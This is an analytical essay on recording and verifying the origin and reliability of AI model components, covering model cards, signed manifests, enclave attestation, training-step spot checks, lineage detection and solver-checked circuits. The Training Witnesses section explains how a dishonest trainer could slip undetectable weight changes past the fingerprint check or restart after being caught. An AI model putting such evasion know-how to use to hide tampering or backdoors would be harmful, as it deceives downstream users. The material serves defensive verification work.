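In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add two five-digit numbers. They documented it far more thoroughly than most developers would, so it makes a good test of how much a record needs. In the following record, which draws on their account, "stated" marks what they describe, "tested" what they report from experiments, "inferred" what follows from the design, and "unresolved" what a user would still have to ask.

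| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Five-digit addition transformer with 2 layers and 3 attention heads per layer | Design stated; exact weight file unresolved |
| Parent components | None | Inferred |
| Data | Computer-generated sums, new at every step, with extra examples of rare carries | Stated; share of rare carries unresolved |
| Training procedure | 30,000 batches of 64 sums; learning rate 0.00008; weight decay 0.1 | Stated; conflicts with the team's list of models |
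| Intended use | Research into verified, reusable components | Inferred |
| Operating conditions | Two whole numbers from 0 to 99,999, each padded to five digits; one token per digit; a plus sign between them and an equals sign after them; a six-digit answer | Stated |
| Test results | 99.9999 per cent of answers correct | Tested; number of test questions unresolved |
| Known failures | None under the operating conditions | Tested; other inputs unresolved |
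| Issuer | Quirke, Neo and Barez, who also built and tested the model | Stated |
| Date and expiry | 2024; expires with any change to the weights, tokenizer or question format | Date stated; expiry inferred |

An ordinary description would probably be "a small transformer that adds five-digit numbers with 99.9999 per cent accuracy". That matches the team's claim, but a developer who relied on it could easily misuse the model.

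Many users would make mistakes because the model's input and output have fixed lengths. It has twelve positions for the question and six for the answer, and certain attention heads do specific jobs at specific positions. To add 144 and 56, a user has to enter 00144+00056=, because without the zeros the digits would be in the wrong positions. The team trained separate models for six and ten digits, and some of those put a plus sign before the answer, which shifts every answer digit by one position.

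Tokenization, which Quirke and colleagues describe in an appendix, is even easier to overlook. Their model receives each digit as a separate token, whereas many language models group several digits into one. A developer who connected the adder to such a host would have to split numbers into digits first. The vocabulary also includes signs for subtraction, multiplication and division, which the team reserved partly for later experiments. The adder will therefore accept 54321−12345= and return digits, although it was trained only to add. The vocabulary size also needs checking, because the team gives it as 14 tokens but lists 15.

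Quirke and colleagues made rare carries more common in the training data, which affects how a reader should interpret the model's accuracy. In 55555+44445, for example, a carry has to travel through all five digits, and the team puts the frequency of such questions at 0.002 per cent. A model that failed only on these would still be right 99.998 per cent of the time. An earlier one-layer model with about 99 per cent accuracy did fail on 77778+22222. Because overall accuracy can miss such failures, the team also wrote a separate set of edge-case tests by hand. They also traced the algorithm by disabling parts of the network. A good record would list the scores on random questions and edge cases separately, with the number of questions for each. Quirke and colleagues define 99.9999 per cent as at most one error in a million, but don't give the number of questions behind their own figure.

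The most surprising gap is in the identity field. The weights are public, so anyone can hash the files, but a user can't tell from the published account which file the detailed verification concerns. The team describes a model trained for 30,000 batches that uses 36 nodes, where a node is the work of one attention head or MLP block at one position. Their list of experimental models contains two five-digit models with two layers, and neither matches this description. One was trained for 15,000 steps and uses 46 nodes, and the other was trained for 40,000 steps and uses 37.

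### What existing formats can hold

An issuer can use an existing layout, the *model card*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It is a short document about a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. Model cards have since become common on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. OWASP describes the cards there as mostly unstructured text. A developer can include or omit any of the ten fields.

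Heredia, López García and colleagues (2025) write in *AI4EOSC* that the metadata in model repositories is often "unstructured and limited", and that the repositories are often cut off from the training process. They are building an alternative, and their claim is a judgement rather than a count of missing entries. OWASP finds that published cards document performance benchmarks more consistently than other measurements, which suggests that a reader will find a score more often than the conditions behind it.

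A *bill of materials* for AI puts such information in a form that programs can read. CycloneDX, one of the main formats, has supported machine-learning models since version 1.5. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), adopted that December, defines version 1.7. A CycloneDX file can identify a model down to a single weight file, list its ancestors and datasets, and include a structured model card. For each test result, it can give a score, a confidence interval and the part of the test set covered. A rival format, SPDX, also has a specification for AI, and Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) document how an open-source community developed it.

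A well-structured record can still contain impossible or conflicting numbers, as teaching examples in OWASP's guide show. The guide's sample test result gives the Qwen-7B model a score of 58.2 with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. The interval should surround the score, and for a test of about 14,000 questions it would run from roughly 57.4 to 59.0. OWASP seems to have centred it on the confidence level, 95 per cent, instead. The guide also lists a context length of 8,192 tokens for the same model in one field and support for up to 131,072 in another, though it presents the second entry as a limitation typical of similar models, not as a finding about this one.

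Governments have also started to recommend what a record should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements in seven groups: the document itself, the system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance indicators. The list separates the document's author from the model's producer, and calls for writing "unknown" where the author lacks a version number or hash. Its performance indicators cover security and operation, such as resistance to manipulation, uptime and response time. No element covers how often the model gets its task right, so a component could meet the whole list without a reliability statement. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, Allan Friedman, who formerly led this work at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said he liked many of the groups but found a lot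 of them "hard to measure or even hard to define" across organisations.

C2PA, a standard first designed to show where images and videos came from, is strongest at recording origin. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a signed manifest that contains a model's hash and lists its "ingredients". An adapter has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. When a user runs an adapter with its base model, the manifest can present either the adapter alone or the pair as the model that produced the output. Listing the pair makes the adapter's dependence on the base model clearer, but C2PA has no guidance yet on how to represent such combinations. Test results and operating conditions would go into a linked model card. C2PA 2.4 also defines an AI disclosure statement. Google's published data definition for this statement requires the model type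 but makes the name and identifier optional, so a valid statement need not identify the model.

AI4EOSC, a European cloud platform for scientists, takes the information for its provenance records from logs. According to its *AI module provenance*, the platform builds a new provenance graph each time an automated process tests and packages a module. The process takes code tests and software-image hashes from one tool, computing resources from another and training settings from a third, and adds the developer's own description. It then links these items with standard relations such as "was generated by". In one example, a user can trace a demonstration module back to build 101 and a particular training run.

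| Format | Origin | Operating conditions | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Free text | Free text | Free text and tables |
| CycloneDX 1.7 | File identifiers, ancestors, datasets | Settings as named values; uses and limitations as text | Scores with subsets and confidence intervals |
| G7 minimum elements | Hashes, producers, lineage, data sources | Input and output properties; known limitations | Security and operation only |
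| C2PA | Signed list of hashed ingredients | Through a linked model card | Through a linked model card |
| AI4EOSC graph | Builds, training runs, computing resources | Training settings and the developer's description | Results logged during training |

CycloneDX comes closest to holding a whole epistemic signature, but none of these formats requires an issuer to mark each value as verified or assumed, or to say when the test evidence expires. An issuer would have to add both, which CycloneDX allows through custom properties.

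### What software can record and what a person has to add

Automatic capture is the best way to record identity, parent components, training settings and dates, because software can copy a hash or a step count without error as soon as it is generated. For the adder, a log linking each weight file to its training run would have settled whether the verified model was trained for 15,000, 30,000 or 40,000 steps.

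The amount of detail in the record depends on how deeply the recording software is built into the training process. Heredia and colleagues collect only what existing tools report, which makes their system easy to add to many set-ups. They contrast it with yProv, which builds recording into the training process and can follow each change to the data, but suits settings where one team controls everything. On AI4EOSC, the record of experiments also depends on researchers choosing to log their runs. The platform checks that a module's description follows the required layout, but this check doesn't show that the description is true.

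Software is less able to record what a detail means. The adder's developers used a notebook that automatically saved the number of digits, 5, along with the rest of the configuration, but somebody has to explain that 5 is the maximum and that shorter numbers need zeros in front. A log can show that all training letters came from adult wards without showing whether the developer thinks the adapter is safe for children. A person also has to judge what the intended use is, why a condition applies, which inputs remain untested and which events should trigger a new test.

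Developers often don't supply the metadata, because they do the work and someone else benefits. Gower and colleagues say earlier schemes for tracing engineering decisions failed for this reason. Their "unresolved" marker keeps the minimum effort low, but they warn that a record could fill up with such markers, and they plan to track how often people use them. They would also have each AI system draft the metadata for its own contributions. This saves time, but on the Apollo questions, language models readily supplied plausible reasons that weren't in the record, so a drafted entry should count as an assumption until a person has checked it.

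A developer can combine the two methods by having the build process fill in the facts it can detect and block publication while any other field is blank. The developer would then have to write an operating condition, a known failure and an expiry, or mark each as unresolved under their own name.

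## Showing where a component came from

A build process can record a component's origin accurately, but the hospital's developers still have only the maker's word that the record describes the adapter they downloaded. The maker can provide evidence by signing the files, training inside secure hardware, or publishing a proof of the training run. Each method proves more than the one before it, but also costs more. If the maker has done none of these, the hospital can compare the adapter's weights with those of known models, which gives weaker evidence but doesn't require the maker's help.

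### Signing the files

A model usually comes as several files, including weights, configuration and tokenizer. If the maker signed each one separately, users would have to collect many signatures, and an attacker could mix validly signed files from different versions. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, therefore recommends a single signed list, called a manifest:

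1. The publisher computes a hash for each file, or for separate portions of a very large file.
2. The publisher puts the hashes into a standard form, so that the same files always give the same manifest, and signs it.
3. The user checks the signature, recomputes the hashes from the files on disk and compares them with the manifest.

The recommended format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). NVIDIA has used it since March 2025 for every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) proposes also listing datasets in the manifest, so that users could look up which models were trained on a poisoned dataset.

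Signing protects the hospital against anyone who alters the adapter after the maker signs it, including the site that distributes it. An insider could change the weights between the end of training and publication, so CoSAI advises makers to sign as early as possible and users to check the signature again just before loading the model. An attacker who steals the signing key can still sign a malicious file. To reduce this risk, the OpenSSF format also accepts short-lived certificates, which leave no long-term key to steal.

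A publisher can sign other claims in the same way, such as "this model came from process P with inputs I" or "this model scored 90 per cent on test T". A signature on a false claim, or on an adapter with a hidden backdoor, still verifies, so CoSAI overstates when it writes that users "can believe the information" in a claim with a valid signature. CoSAI adds that users who discover a false claim can stop trusting the signer, but by then the hospital may have been using the adapter for months.

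### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner and operating system cannot tamper with. The processor can also sign a statement about which program ran there. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses this feature to make model cards verifiable. It uses Intel's version, SGX, in which the protected area is called an *enclave*.

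When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of the program, including the measuring script and its machine-learning library. The script hashes its input files as it reads them, runs the training or test, and hashes the result. The processor then signs the program's hash and the result. To check this signed statement, a verifier confirms that the signature comes from a genuine Intel chip and looks up the program's hash in a list of approved programs and the claims each may be used to support.

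| Task in the enclave | What the signed statement links | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a dataset | The dataset and a property, such as its sex ratio | 0.36–2.05% |
| Train a model | The data, architecture, settings and finished model | At most 0.32% |
| Test a model | The model, test set and accuracy | At most 0.35% |
| Answer one query | The model, input and output | 40–3,955% |

A verifier can join these statements wherever they contain the same hash. For example, the hospital could confirm that a particular answer came from a model with a known accuracy, trained on a particular dataset.

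Signing a single answer takes about 30 milliseconds, often longer than computing it. Duddu and colleagues suggest having the processor certify a key once, which the enclave then uses to sign each answer in software. They list the added time as 0.17 to 1.17 per cent, but their measured times give 17 to 117 per cent.

The percentages also exclude the overhead of the enclave itself, because the team compared each task with the same task run in an enclave without attestation. Their largest model had 14.7 million parameters, and training a text classifier with 2 million took 59 hours on an ordinary server processor. They planned to support NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor with similar protections, which would make larger models practical.

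The hospital would have to trust the chip manufacturer, whose keys certify the enclaves. Anyone who extracts an enclave's signing key can forge its statements, and Van Bulck and colleagues extracted such keys from SGX in their 2018 *Foreshadow* attack. The hospital would also have to trust whoever vouches for facts that no program can compute. An enclave can show that the adapter came from a dataset with a particular hash, but someone else has to confirm that the dataset contains real discharge letters from adult wards. An attestation also shows only that a program ran, so the program may still contain errors. If a maker attests to training with a privacy method but a bug in the code breaks the privacy guarantee, the attestation will still be valid.

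### Proofs of training

Without secure hardware, a verifier could check a training run by repeating it, but this takes as much computation as the original run. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed *proof-of-learning*, in which the trainer saves intermediate versions of the model so that a verifier can repeat only selected parts of the run. According to Duddu and colleagues, later researchers found this method easy to evade. Frequent saving is also impractical for large models.

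In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a system that stores a short fingerprint of the weights at every training step and repeats a few randomly chosen steps while training is still running. They designed it for research leaderboards, where readers need to know that nobody trained a model on the test questions.

At step i, a trainer has the current weights θᵢ and the optimizer state sᵢ, a set of running statistics that helps determine the next adjustment. The trainer combines them with a batch of data dᵢ to compute

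(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

where f is the update procedure that the trainer declared at the start. An attesting program on the trainer's machine follows each step:

1. It records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the data before the update.
2. It records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state after the update.
3. It uses a hash of these records to draw a random number, which decides whether to replay the step. In the tests the probability was 1 per cent.
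4. If it replays the step, it runs f again on the original values and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous record, and discards the signing key.

The records form a *hash chain*, in which each record contains the hash of the one before it. Anyone who alters an old record changes its hash, so it no longer matches the hash stored in the next record. The program draws the steps it will replay using fingerprints it has already recorded, so the trainer can't find out which steps those are before deciding where to cheat. When the trainer releases the model, the program adds a hash of the complete weights to the chain, so users can check that the file they download matches.

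The program also measures the size of f, since a trainer could otherwise hide undeclared training data in the code.

#### The fingerprint of the weights

To make the fingerprint, the program multiplies each table of weights θ by a fixed table Q with far fewer columns, and hashes the product θQ. Q's columns are made from random numbers, adjusted so that each column has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. This multiplication, called a *projection*, is fast enough to do at every step.

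A projection discards information, so it does not detect every change to the weights. If a trainer adds δ to a row of weights, the row's product with Q stays the same only when δQ = 0. For example, if the row has three weights and Q is the single column (0.60, 0.64, 0.48), changing any one weight changes the product. But adding 0.64 to the first weight and subtracting 0.60 from the second leaves it the same, because 0.64 × 0.60 − 0.60 × 0.64 = 0. More generally, Liu and Sharma prove that if Q has l columns, an undetected change must alter at least l + 1 weights in the row.

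#### Questions about the data

The program also records a hash of every run of L consecutive tokens in the training data, where L is the length of the shortest passage that counts as a sample. A verifier can check whether a passage of L tokens was in the training data by hashing it and searching the record for that hash.

This would tell the hospital whether its own letters were in the adapter's training data, without the maker handing over anyone else's letters. But the search only finds exact text. If the maker replaced patients' names before training, passages containing those names would no longer match. The search would also miss a reworded test question.

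#### Tests and overheads

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On a model with 2.02 billion parameters split across two graphics processors, the system made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. This setting was favourable because the program could copy data while the processors waited for each other.

They also simulated trainers who swapped, added or left out training data. Replaying 1 per cent of the steps caught these changes almost every time at levels other researchers have found sufficient to poison a model. An older statistical method couldn't reliably detect added data. The false data in these tests were spread evenly over the run, which makes them easier to catch than data packed into a few steps.

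### How much a spot check proves

Suppose that a replay always exposes a false step. If the program replays each step with probability p, then k false steps all escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.01 this gives:

| False steps | Probability that all escape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

The check therefore usually catches a trainer who cheats throughout the run but often misses one who cheats briefly. If fewer than about 460 steps are false, the verifier has to do more replays to have a 99 per cent chance of catching the trainer.

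A trainer who gets caught could also start again. Liu and Sharma forbid this by counting an abandoned run as a failure. They add that a dishonest trainer would need about 100 full runs on average to succeed, but that number doesn't follow from the formula. With 100 false steps, a trainer would succeed on 37 per cent of attempts and need fewer than three runs on average. The rule against restarts is therefore essential, and somebody other than the trainer has to count the attempts.

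The bound that Liu and Sharma actually prove is much weaker than (1 − p)ᵏ. Leaving out a negligible term for the chance of breaking the cryptography, they show that k false steps escape with probability at most

(1 − p·g/N)ᵏ

where N is the number of weights in the model and g is the smallest number of weights that an invisible change must alter. For a model with 100 million weights and a g of 42, the bound for 500 false steps is 99.9998 per cent, which is almost no guarantee at all.

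The bound is so weak because it has to cover a trainer who performs the declared step honestly and then adds a change that the projection cannot detect. A replay gives the same fingerprint and optimizer state. The program also compares one randomly chosen weight, but it will almost certainly miss the 42 that differ. Training on undeclared data, a more ordinary kind of cheating, would normally alter the optimizer state too, so any replay of that step would expose it. The figures in the table are a fair guide for that kind of cheating.

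Experiments suggest that the undetectable changes are hard to exploit. Liu and Sharma searched for changes to a 100-million-parameter model that would alter its answers to chosen texts without changing the projection. The fingerprint detected every attempt, probably because computers round their results, so the cancellation is never exact. In a separate test with random changes, the changes that the fingerprint missed had almost no effect on the model's output. The proof doesn't rule out that a more skilful attacker could do better.

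#### Trusting the attesting program

All of this assumes the trainer can't forge the attesting program's output, even though the program runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma hide its keys and logic in deliberately obscure code, a technique known as *white-box cryptography*. They call this an engineering assumption and don't claim that the code is completely secure. As a test, they gave an AI agent the software and told it to forge a valid record. The agent failed after eight hours, which is much weaker evidence than a professional security audit.

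The witness also begins with the trainer's starting weights, which for the hospital's adapter include the whole base model. The record could show that the maker trained the adapter only on the declared letters, but not what the base model was trained on. Liu and Sharma point out that the verifier can inspect the starting weights, but inspection seldom reveals what a network has learned.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

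A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a verifier check that a computation was done correctly without seeing its private inputs. A developer could use one to show that a model was produced by running a declared procedure on a particular dataset, while keeping the data and weights secret. Unlike a spot check, the proof covers every step of training, so a single incorrect step would invalidate it. The hospital would have to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not a chip manufacturer or a hidden program.

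The drawback is that the proofs take a long time to compute. Duddu and colleagues cite a 2023 scheme by Garg and colleagues that took 72 seconds for one pass over about 262,000 records, using logistic regression, a far simpler model than a neural network. Liu and Sharma cite a newer system, by Sun and colleagues, that needs just under a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 2 billion would need about 200 seconds per update, and the proofs for a run of 100,000 updates would take about 230 days. Training Witnesses, by comparison, adds 19 per cent to the training time. Many of the proof schemes also work only for particular network designs or training methods.

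Adapters are a more promising case because they have few trainable weights, although a proof would still have to cover the computation that passes through the base model. Liu and Sharma also suggest combining the two approaches by running the attesting program inside a system that produces zero-knowledge proofs of ordinary software. The trainer would then prove only the hashing and checking, which take much less computation than training, and the verifier wouldn't need to trust the obscured code. Their own implementation doesn't do this, for reasons of speed.

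Even a perfect proof of training, like an enclave, shows only which file was used as training data, so the hospital would still need someone to vouch for the letters in that file.

### Inferring descent from the weights

Most components come with none of this evidence. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), companies that download models from public sites rarely keep records of how they alter them. A publisher can also claim to have trained a model from scratch when the model is a modified copy of someone else's.

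Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, released in April 2026, looks for traces of a parent model in the weights. It relies on the fact that two networks with the same design end up with very different weights if they are trained separately, whereas fine-tuning usually leaves much of the original pattern in place. The kit compares two models on five features:

- the angles between the vectors that represent different tokens
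- the lengths of those vectors
- the values in the normalisation layers, which change little during fine-tuning
- the overall size of the weights in each layer
- the weights in corresponding layers.

It combines these into a score between 0 and 1. A user can compare two models or search about 150 known base models for a model's likely parent. A separate adapter file usually contains no token vectors or normalisation layers, so the method is better suited to finding the base model after somebody has merged an adapter into it.

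Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, and it got four of the 111 wrong. The errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to four or replacing its whole vocabulary. This result probably overstates the kit's accuracy somewhat, because Cisco also used a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one, to set the weight of each feature. The pairs included many ordinary modifications but no attempts to disguise a stolen model.

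The scoring rules also have a flaw. Before examining any weights, the kit compares the two models' configuration files, and if the designs match closely enough, it reports a "Confirmed Match". Two teams that independently trained models to the same published design could therefore get a confirmed match even if their models shared no weights. The kit reports a separate score for the weights, which is worth checking.

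#### The Nemotron models

In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) used only the weight score to study NVIDIA's Nemotron models. According to NVIDIA's documentation, some of these started from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, while others started from Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's own weights. For each Nemotron model, the team found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen. They repeated this with a second method, from the company VAIL, that compares how models respond to fixed inputs.

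| Documented starting point | Qwen share of similar models, by weights | Qwen share of similar models, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods put the groups in the order that the documentation would suggest, so traces of a parent model can survive further training by another company. But these averages are a poor guide to any one model. Measured by weights, the Qwen share ranged from 7 to 33 per cent both among the models that started from Qwen and among those that started from NVIDIA's own weights. Chang and colleagues therefore treat similarity as a reason to investigate a model's origin, not as proof of it.

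### What counts as descent

NVIDIA's own models resembled Qwen more in behaviour than in weights. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain the difference, although Chang and colleagues couldn't rule out other causes, such as the different catalogues. If the training data is the reason, it isn't obvious whether NVIDIA's models descend from Qwen.

Cisco found that licensors, standards bodies and AI laboratories define descent differently, and published its own definition, the Model Provenance Constitution. Under this definition, one model descends from another if its maker started from the other's weights, converted or merged them, or trained the new model to imitate the other, which is called *distillation*. Sharing a design, a tokenizer or training data doesn't count. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B count as unrelated despite their names, because Meta trained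 each from scratch. Models also count as unrelated when the evidence is doubtful, since a false accusation of copying can do immediate harm.

The hardest distinction to defend concerns distillation. Chang and colleagues explain that formal distillation creates a link under the Constitution, but training on text that another model wrote does not. In both cases the new model learns from the old one's output and could pick up the same errors. A narrow definition makes sense for enforcing a licence that covers copies of the weights. But the hospital wants to know whether a fault in one model could have reached its adapter, and the definition leaves out one way that could have happened.

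The issuer of a record can avoid the dispute by stating separately which model supplied the starting weights, which one the maker distilled, and which ones wrote training examples. If the issuer inferred a parent from the weights, it should mark the entry as inferred and give the tool, its version and the score.

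## Measuring and stating reliability

Even with a complete account of the adapter's origin, the hospital's developers can't tell how often it gets a drug or dose wrong. For most components, a tester can only estimate that rate from a sample of inputs, but a few are so small that a tester can prove how they behave or try every possible input.

### What a clean test supports

Suppose a component fails on a proportion p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same population. The probability that the component gets all n right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test by setting this probability to 5 per cent:

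(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a clean result would occur less than one time in 20. After 1,000 letters without an error, the hospital can be fairly confident that the adapter fails on no more than 0.3 per cent of such letters. A claim of at most one error per million needs about three million clean trials, and more if the tester finds any failures:

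| Failures in n trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed to claim at most one per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 million |

The rule assumes independent trials, so repeated inputs don't count as extra trials. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, reports a pilot test set of 128 prompts that contained only 16 distinct prompts, each repeated eight times. If there were no failures, 128 independent prompts would put the failure rate below 2.3 per cent, but 16 would only put it below 17 per cent. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it counted 1,000 letters that all followed one doctor's template as 1,000 independent tests.

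The rule also fails if developers chose the component because it did well on the test inputs. Somani searched a language model for a circuit that picks the right closing bracket, and the chosen circuit made no mistakes on the 256 prompts used for the search. On 256 new prompts it made nine, a rate of 3.5 per cent, although 256 trials without a mistake would normally rule out an error rate above 1.2 per cent.

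### Rare inputs

A random test includes each kind of input only about as often as that kind occurs. If one kind makes up 0.002 per cent of inputs, a test of 10,000 random inputs has a probability of (1 − 0.00002)^10,000, or about 82 per cent, of containing none of it. A component that fails on every such input could therefore easily get a perfect score.

Quirke and colleagues describe long carries in addition as "exceedingly rare", and counting digit pairs confirms this for five-digit questions. A carry passes through all five digits only if the units digits add up to at least 10, which is true of 45 of the 100 possible pairs. Each of the other four pairs must add up to exactly 9, which is true of 10 of the 100. The combined probability is 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or 0.0045 per cent, so a random test of 10,000 questions has a 64 per cent chance of containing no such carry.

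Deliberately generating questions with these long carries is more efficient than running a bigger random test. There are only 450,000 such questions, so a tester could try every one. A random test of one million questions would include about 45 of them, and even if the model got all 45 right, it could still fail on up to 6.4 per cent of such questions.

Inputs that are rare in a random test may be common in use. Adding prices such as 49.99 and 50.01, for example, produces long carries much more often than adding random digits does. No formula lists the difficult cases for discharge letters, so the tester has to think of them, collect enough of each and report the results separately.

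### The known-good addition models

Quirke and colleagues' *known-good* standard requires that developers understand the component's algorithm, that they have identified and tested its edge cases, and that the component is 99.9999 per cent accurate. Understanding the algorithm also helps them work out where to look for edge cases.

Their transformers write an answer from left to right, so they have to know whether a carry will reach the first digit before they have written any of the others. The team found that the models do this by sorting each pair of digits into three classes:

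- 0 if the pair adds up to 8 or less, so it can't produce a carry
- 1 if it adds up to 10 or more, so it always produces one
- U, for uncertain, if it adds up to 9, so it produces a carry only if it receives one from the right.

For the units digits, 9 counts as 0, because no carry can come from the right. (The published formula assigns 0 to every units pair, which must be a slip, since 4 + 6 clearly produces a carry.) The model then combines the classes with a rule that the team calls TriAdd:

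TriAdd(X, Y) = Y if X is U, and X otherwise

In 44444 + 55556, the units digits add up to 10, so their class is 1. Each of the other four pairs adds up to 9, so their class is U. The carry out of the tens is TriAdd(U, 1) = 1. The same step gives a carry of 1 out of the hundreds, the thousands and the ten-thousands, so the first digit of the answer is 1. For each of the next four digits, the model computes 9 + 1 = 10 and keeps the 0. The units digit is also 0, so the answer is 100000. If the second number were 55555, the units class would be 0, no pair would produce a carry, and the answer would be 099999, so changing the last digit of the question by one changes all six digits of the answer.

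To check whether the network works this way, the team disabled its 36 active nodes and recorded which answers went wrong. Disabling one attention head at the last digit of the question, for example, damaged the first four digits of the answer but not the last two, as expected if the head helps compute the carry out of the tens. The team couldn't tell whether the head's output takes two values or three, but the algorithm would work either way with small changes. They also wrote the algorithm as an ordinary program and ran a million additions without an error, which shows that the algorithm is correct but not that the network follows it.

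The team found the same algorithm in seven models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. They call the models "verified" because changing parts of the network changed the output as the algorithm predicted. This is causal evidence rather than proof, which would have to cover all ten billion possible questions.

#### What the later tests add

Quirke and colleagues later expanded the study to 46 models in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. This version reports the number of test questions, one million per model, which the earlier account left out. Nine of the 16 addition models made no mistakes. By the 3/n rule, their error rates could still be as high as three per million, so a perfect score doesn't establish the rate of one per million that the known-good standard requires. In the expanded study, 29 models meet an easier threshold of fewer than ten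 failures per million.

The team also publishes a 95 per cent interval for each model, but some are too narrow. A 14-digit model failed on 199 questions in a million, and its published interval ends at 200 per million when it should end at about 229.

The causal evidence is stronger in this version. An automated search found the same basic circuit in all 27 accurate models that can add, although different attention heads implemented it in different models. In four models, the team replaced internal values to change only the carry that decided a particular digit, and only that digit changed. To test whether the circuit was sufficient, they kept 48 of the 152 nodes in a five-digit model and replaced the others with their average values. The model kept 94 per cent of its accuracy, or 62 per cent with a harsher kind of replacement, but none when the 48 nodes were chosen at random.

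These results leave little doubt that the team found the right parts. But a circuit that loses 6 per cent of the accuracy falls far short of explaining an error rate of one in a million. Knowing the mechanism makes the measured error rate more believable, but testing is still needed to establish that rate.

A component's reliability figure also has to come from a test of the same weights. Two subtraction models had the same design and number of training steps and differed only in their random seed. One failed on two questions in a million and the other on 3,889. An issuer who retrains a component therefore needs a new reliability figure, even when using a proven recipe.

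### Circuits checked by a solver

Researchers who want a proof can use an *SMT solver*, a program that works out whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. They encode the circuit's computation and ask the solver for an input in the declared range on which the circuit and a simple reference rule give different answers. If no such input exists, the circuit follows the rule throughout that range. If one exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample.

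Work of this kind is still limited to small models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes two other approaches, neither of which yet scales to modern transformers. Gross and colleagues used an explanation of a model's mechanism to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy, and Hadad and colleagues found circuits that provably agree with the whole model across a continuous range of inputs.

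In May 2026, Somani used a solver to prove several properties of two circuits in a model with about 8,000 parameters. One circuit chose between a single and a double quotation mark to close an open quotation, and the other chose between two closing brackets. Each task had only 128 possible inputs, so Somani could also run them all as a cross-check. The solver was more useful for proving that the answer stayed the same if the circuit's final internal values shifted by any amount up to a fixed limit, because no finite test could establish this.

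The same method failed on a model the size of GPT-2 small, because attention multiplies activations together and the resulting equations were too hard for the solver. By July, Somani had a verified quotation-mark circuit at that size, but only after changing the model considerably:

1. Somani used a model with simpler operations in place of two standard ones that are hard to encode exactly, then trained it for another 5,000 steps while removing its normalisation layers.
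2. A search for the quotation-mark circuit led to two attention heads. Somani replaced the calculation by which these heads choose where to look with short programs based on the identity and position of tokens.
3. Somani then retrained only the weights that carry the two heads' output, and used hashes to confirm that all the other weights had stayed the same.
4. A new search on the altered model dropped one of the heads. The remaining circuit has three edges, running from the input through the first MLP block and the other head to the output.

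This circuit was simple enough for the checking program to use only exact arithmetic, without search. In 67 seconds, the program confirmed that the circuit chose the right quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in the declared set. It also confirmed that each edge was necessary for half of the prompts, and that small shifts in the circuit's final values would not alter its answers. The changes to the model made it slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

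The proof covers only the 1,280 prompts, a very small fraction of the sentences that contain a quotation. Somani acknowledges that running those prompts would have been enough to compare the answers. Somani used all the prompts to build the circuit and kept none for testing, so the result doesn't support a 3/n estimate for other prompts. The circuit fails on a short artificial input outside the set, which a solver had already found. The proof also covers only the choice between the two quotation marks, so the whole model could still prefer a third token.

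The proof also doesn't show that the model depends on the circuit. When Somani disabled the two original heads, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it had another way of doing most of the task. In an earlier attempt, Somani retrained the whole model around the new programs until it got every prompt right. It still got them all right when Somani removed the programs, so a proof about them would have described a part the model didn't need.

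### Trying every input

When a component has few enough possible inputs, a tester can try them all. NeuralVerified's *Neural AArch64* is a collection of small networks that reproduce operations of an ARM processor. According to their author, each network matches a reference on every input it can receive. One of them expands a 13-bit code into a 64-bit pattern, so it has 2¹³, or 8,192, possible inputs. Another adds two 8-bit numbers and a carry, so it has 2¹⁷, or 131,072.

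This kind of result has no sampling error. If the network is right on all 8,192 inputs, its failure rate on them is zero regardless of how often each one occurs in use. So far the evidence is the author's own statement, but anyone with the weights and a correct reference could easily repeat a test this small.

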